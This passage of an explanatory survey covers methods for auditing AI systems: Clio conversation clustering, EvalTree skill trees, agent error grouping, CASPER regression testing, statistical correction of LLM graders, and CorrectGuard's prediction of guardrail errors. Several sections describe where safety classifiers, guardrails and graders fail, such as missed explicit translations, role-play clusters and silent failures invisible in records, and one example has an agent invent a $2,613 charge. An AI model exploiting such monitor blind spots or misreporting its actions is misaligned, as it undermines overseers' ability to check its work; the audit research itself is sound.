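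The minimum cluster size protects privacy but can hide small failure groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives the example of Clio removing clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. With that threshold, Clio would keep cluster C from the running example in a sample of 100,000 inputs, where it would have 500 members, but remove it in a sample of 5,000, where it would have about 25. Anthropic drops the minimum when it investigates abuse, and restricts those results to a few authorised staff.

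Clio's clusters show what people ask for, but not how well the model answers. Tamkin and colleagues came closer to an audit when they used the clusters to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. A language model scored how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. Across clusters, the average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged.

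The clusters where the classifiers and the language model disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged 31% of conversations, though some of the other 69% may have been harmless rather than missed. The researchers treated the language model's scores as correct, so some disagreements may be the model's mistakes. They recommend treating clusters as leads for further investigation.

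### EvalTree: test questions grouped by skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the questions in a benchmark by the skill they require. A language model describes the skill needed for each question without mentioning the question's specific content. A text network converts the descriptions into representations, and k-means divides these into clusters, then keeps dividing each cluster until every question is on its own. At each division, the method picks the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score. A language model then names each group from the descriptions of its subgroups.

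The result is a tree with an error rate at every node. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

EvalTree lists a model's weaknesses by starting at the top of the tree and testing whether accuracy at each node is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a node only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all of the node's sufficiently large subgroups. If a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the method continues down the tree instead of reporting "algebra".

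Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes tested, so some nodes may look weak by chance. But when they checked the weak nodes on separate questions, accuracy was generally below the threshold.

An auditor can place deployment prompts in the tree the same way, by describing the skill each one needs and following the nearest cluster centre at every branch. This assigns every prompt to a group, even if it needs a skill the benchmark never tested, so the auditor should set aside prompts that are far from their group's centre.

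Zeng and colleagues also used the weaknesses to create training data. They had a language model write new mathematics problems, guided either by the weak nodes or by a general description of the benchmark. Training on the targeted problems raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of problems written from the general description.

One apparent weakness of GPT-4 was a labelling problem. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of prompts about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these prompts asked for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that supplied it over those that refused.

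### Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose: agent errors grouped by type

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's errors after a language model has graded the agent's work. The agent first talks to a simulated user, who is either an expert giving complete instructions or a novice giving vague ones. The grader then reads the record of the conversation and the agent's actions. For each of the task's subgoals, such as turning on the Wi-Fi, it judges several times whether the agent succeeded.

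If any of these verdicts is "not achieved", a language model reads the grader's explanation and gives the error a short name. It then merges similar names into broader types. Because a language model does the merging, there is no distance measure to check, and another run might merge the errors differently. But the subgoals show how many times the agent could have made each error, which clusters of errors alone do not.

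One error in a long task can also cause others. In one attempt at an airline task, the agent invented a charge of $2,613, more than the real cost. This stopped it from making the booking and led to three more errors. An auditor who counted all four would overstate how often the agent makes independent errors, so it is safer to count failed tasks and group them by their first error.

Chong and colleagues added the errors they found to the agents' instructions. The largest gains were 8 and 10 percentage points, on two measures of how quickly an agent makes progress. Most results improved on ToolSandbox, a set of everyday tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. On five airline tasks, some results improved and others got worse. The researchers chose these tasks because agents had done badly on them, so even an unchanged agent might have done a little better on a second attempt.

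They also compared the grader's verdicts with a person's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across four agents and two sets of tasks. The researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises all the values. The two lowest, 0.60 and 0.71, both came from the agent built on GPT-4.1, the same model as the grader. Each value is based on about 40 subgoals or fewer, so this is weak evidence of a bias, but it is a good reason not to assume a grader is equally reliable everywhere.

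People disagreed with the error labels on 6% to 23% of subgoals. The grader also misses silent failures, because it checks only the record. If the record shows a refund that never reached the database, the grader will probably count it as a success.

### CASPER: choosing what to retest after a change

Developers often change an agent's prompt or the model behind it, and rerunning every test is expensive. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) group tests into slices to decide where to look first. They first run the old version on every test and record which tasks succeeded, along with ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of steps it spent on testing. One measure compares the files the agent edited with those in the accepted solution, so the method suits tests with known answers better than live traffic.

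An evolutionary search then tries many ways of dividing the tasks, looking for slices in which the agent worked similarly and either succeeded on nearly every task or failed on nearly every one. The developers run the new version on one to four tasks from each slice. A classifier uses the change in failure rate and the share of the slice tested to predict whether the whole slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. Slices predicted to have got worse go to the top of the list.

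Muse and colleagues tested four changes on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench. For each change, they trained the classifier on the other three.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse | Share of these missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 20% |
| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 34% |
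| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 12% |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 25% |

The agent did worse on some slices even when it improved a great deal overall. Running one task per slice takes 52 to 60 runs instead of 500, almost 90% fewer. Running four tasks per slice cuts the number by a little over half. On a measure of how early the worsened slices appear in the list, CASPER beat a random order by 8% to 34% with one task per slice and by 37% to 46% with four.

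However, a random order is an easy baseline to beat. In most slices the old version either solved every task or failed every task, and a slice with no successes can't get worse. Developers could beat a random order without any new runs by starting with the slices where the old version solved at least one task. Muse and colleagues did not test this ordering. They also counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure than before. Agents can succeed and fail at the same task on different attempts, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

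### When another model supplies the labels

Agents can produce far more work than people can check. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose agent investigates faults on a cloud platform hundreds of times a day, taking several dozen steps each time. Small language models can grade all of these investigations at an acceptable cost. But the company had no correct verdicts on individual steps to compare the grades against, so it could only judge qualitatively that the small models were good enough.

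An auditor can correct for a grader's mistakes if their rates are known. Let d be the detection rate, the share of real failures that the grader flags, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is r, the grader flags a share

p = d × r + f × (1 − r)

of all outputs. Solving for r gives

r = (p − f) / (d − f)

or the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It works only if the grader does better than guessing, which means that d has to be greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

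Suppose the auditor has checked a grader on familiar prompts and found a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On an unfamiliar cluster, the true detection rate is 70% and the true false-alarm rate is 15%, perhaps because the grader and the audited model lack the same knowledge. The table shows the failure rate that each pair of rates implies.

| Share of outputs flagged | Using 90% and 5% | Using 70% and 15% |
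|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 2% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 41% | 45% |
| 60% | 65% | 82% |

When the grader flags 40% of outputs, using the wrong rates changes the result by only four points. When it flags 16%, the same mistake would lead the auditor to report a failure rate of 13% for a cluster where the real rate is 2%. The auditor therefore needs to check the grader within each cluster that matters.

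*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a small set of pairs with known answers to correct a model's judgements on a much larger set. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs, and they state that this assumes the rates are the same throughout. The sample is also small. With only 70 similar pairs, the estimated share of similar pairs that the model recognises is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

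A correction is also less precise when d and f are close together, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this and about reusing one check for several audited models, which assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which outputs people should check to shorten it.

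Checking the detection rate within a cluster can be difficult. If the model fails on 10% of a cluster, 100 human verdicts will include only about ten failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an estimate that doesn't require d or f. In its simplest form, it adjusts the grader's flag rate with a random sample that people have checked, much as Fogliato and colleagues adjusted predicted correctness:

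failure rate = human rate in the sample + (grader's flag rate in the whole cluster − grader's flag rate in the sample)

If people find failures in 30% of the sample, and the grader flags 34% of the sample and 40% of the whole cluster, the estimate is 36%.

The benefit of adding an automated grader depends on its accuracy. In a cluster with a true failure rate of 40%, 100 human verdicts alone give a margin of error of about 10 points. Suppose the grader also judges every output in the cluster. If it flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable outputs, the margin falls to about 5 points. If it flags 70% of failures and 15% of acceptable outputs, the margin is still about 9 points, so the grader is hardly worth using.

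Agreement between two model graders can't replace the human check, because both models can make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues report that two language models labelling the same agent records agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. This is good evidence that the labelling questions were clear.

### Predicting errors on data nobody may read

Privacy rules sometimes prevent people from reading any of a system's inputs. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a model can predict another system's errors in this situation. They audited three guardrails, which are models that decide whether a text is harmful or an attempt to manipulate an AI system. They left out each of 13 datasets in turn and tested the predictor on it, so the predictor never had labelled examples from the test dataset.

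The best predictors on average were versions of GPT-5.4 given ten labelled examples from other datasets. For each guardrail, the table compares the best version with trusting every decision the guardrail made.

| Guardrail | Accuracy if every decision is trusted | Accuracy of the predictor | Datasets on which the predictor did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
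| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

For Qwen3Guard, the average gain was 11 points, but on seven of the 13 datasets the predictor was no better than trusting the guardrail. An auditor with an unlabelled cluster can't tell whether the predictor would be better on that cluster.

GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Other predictors also gave probabilities, but these were badly calibrated on new datasets. Even the best one's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The order of the scores was more useful. Keeping only the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of decisions reduced the error rate from 33%–44% to at most 10%. However, the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

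Some privacy rules also prevent other models from reading the text. Faulkner and colleagues simulated this by giving a predictor only a scrambled string of ones and zeros for each input. At the same 10% error rate, the predictor could retain 14% of decisions for one guardrail and less than 2% for the other two.

Faulkner and colleagues recommend using these predictions to rank decisions or withhold doubtful ones, but not to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. Likewise, an auditor can use predicted correctness to decide which clusters to label first, but has to calculate the error rate from labels. If nobody is allowed to read the inputs in a suspect cluster, the auditor can't obtain a confirmation set and should report the cluster as untested.
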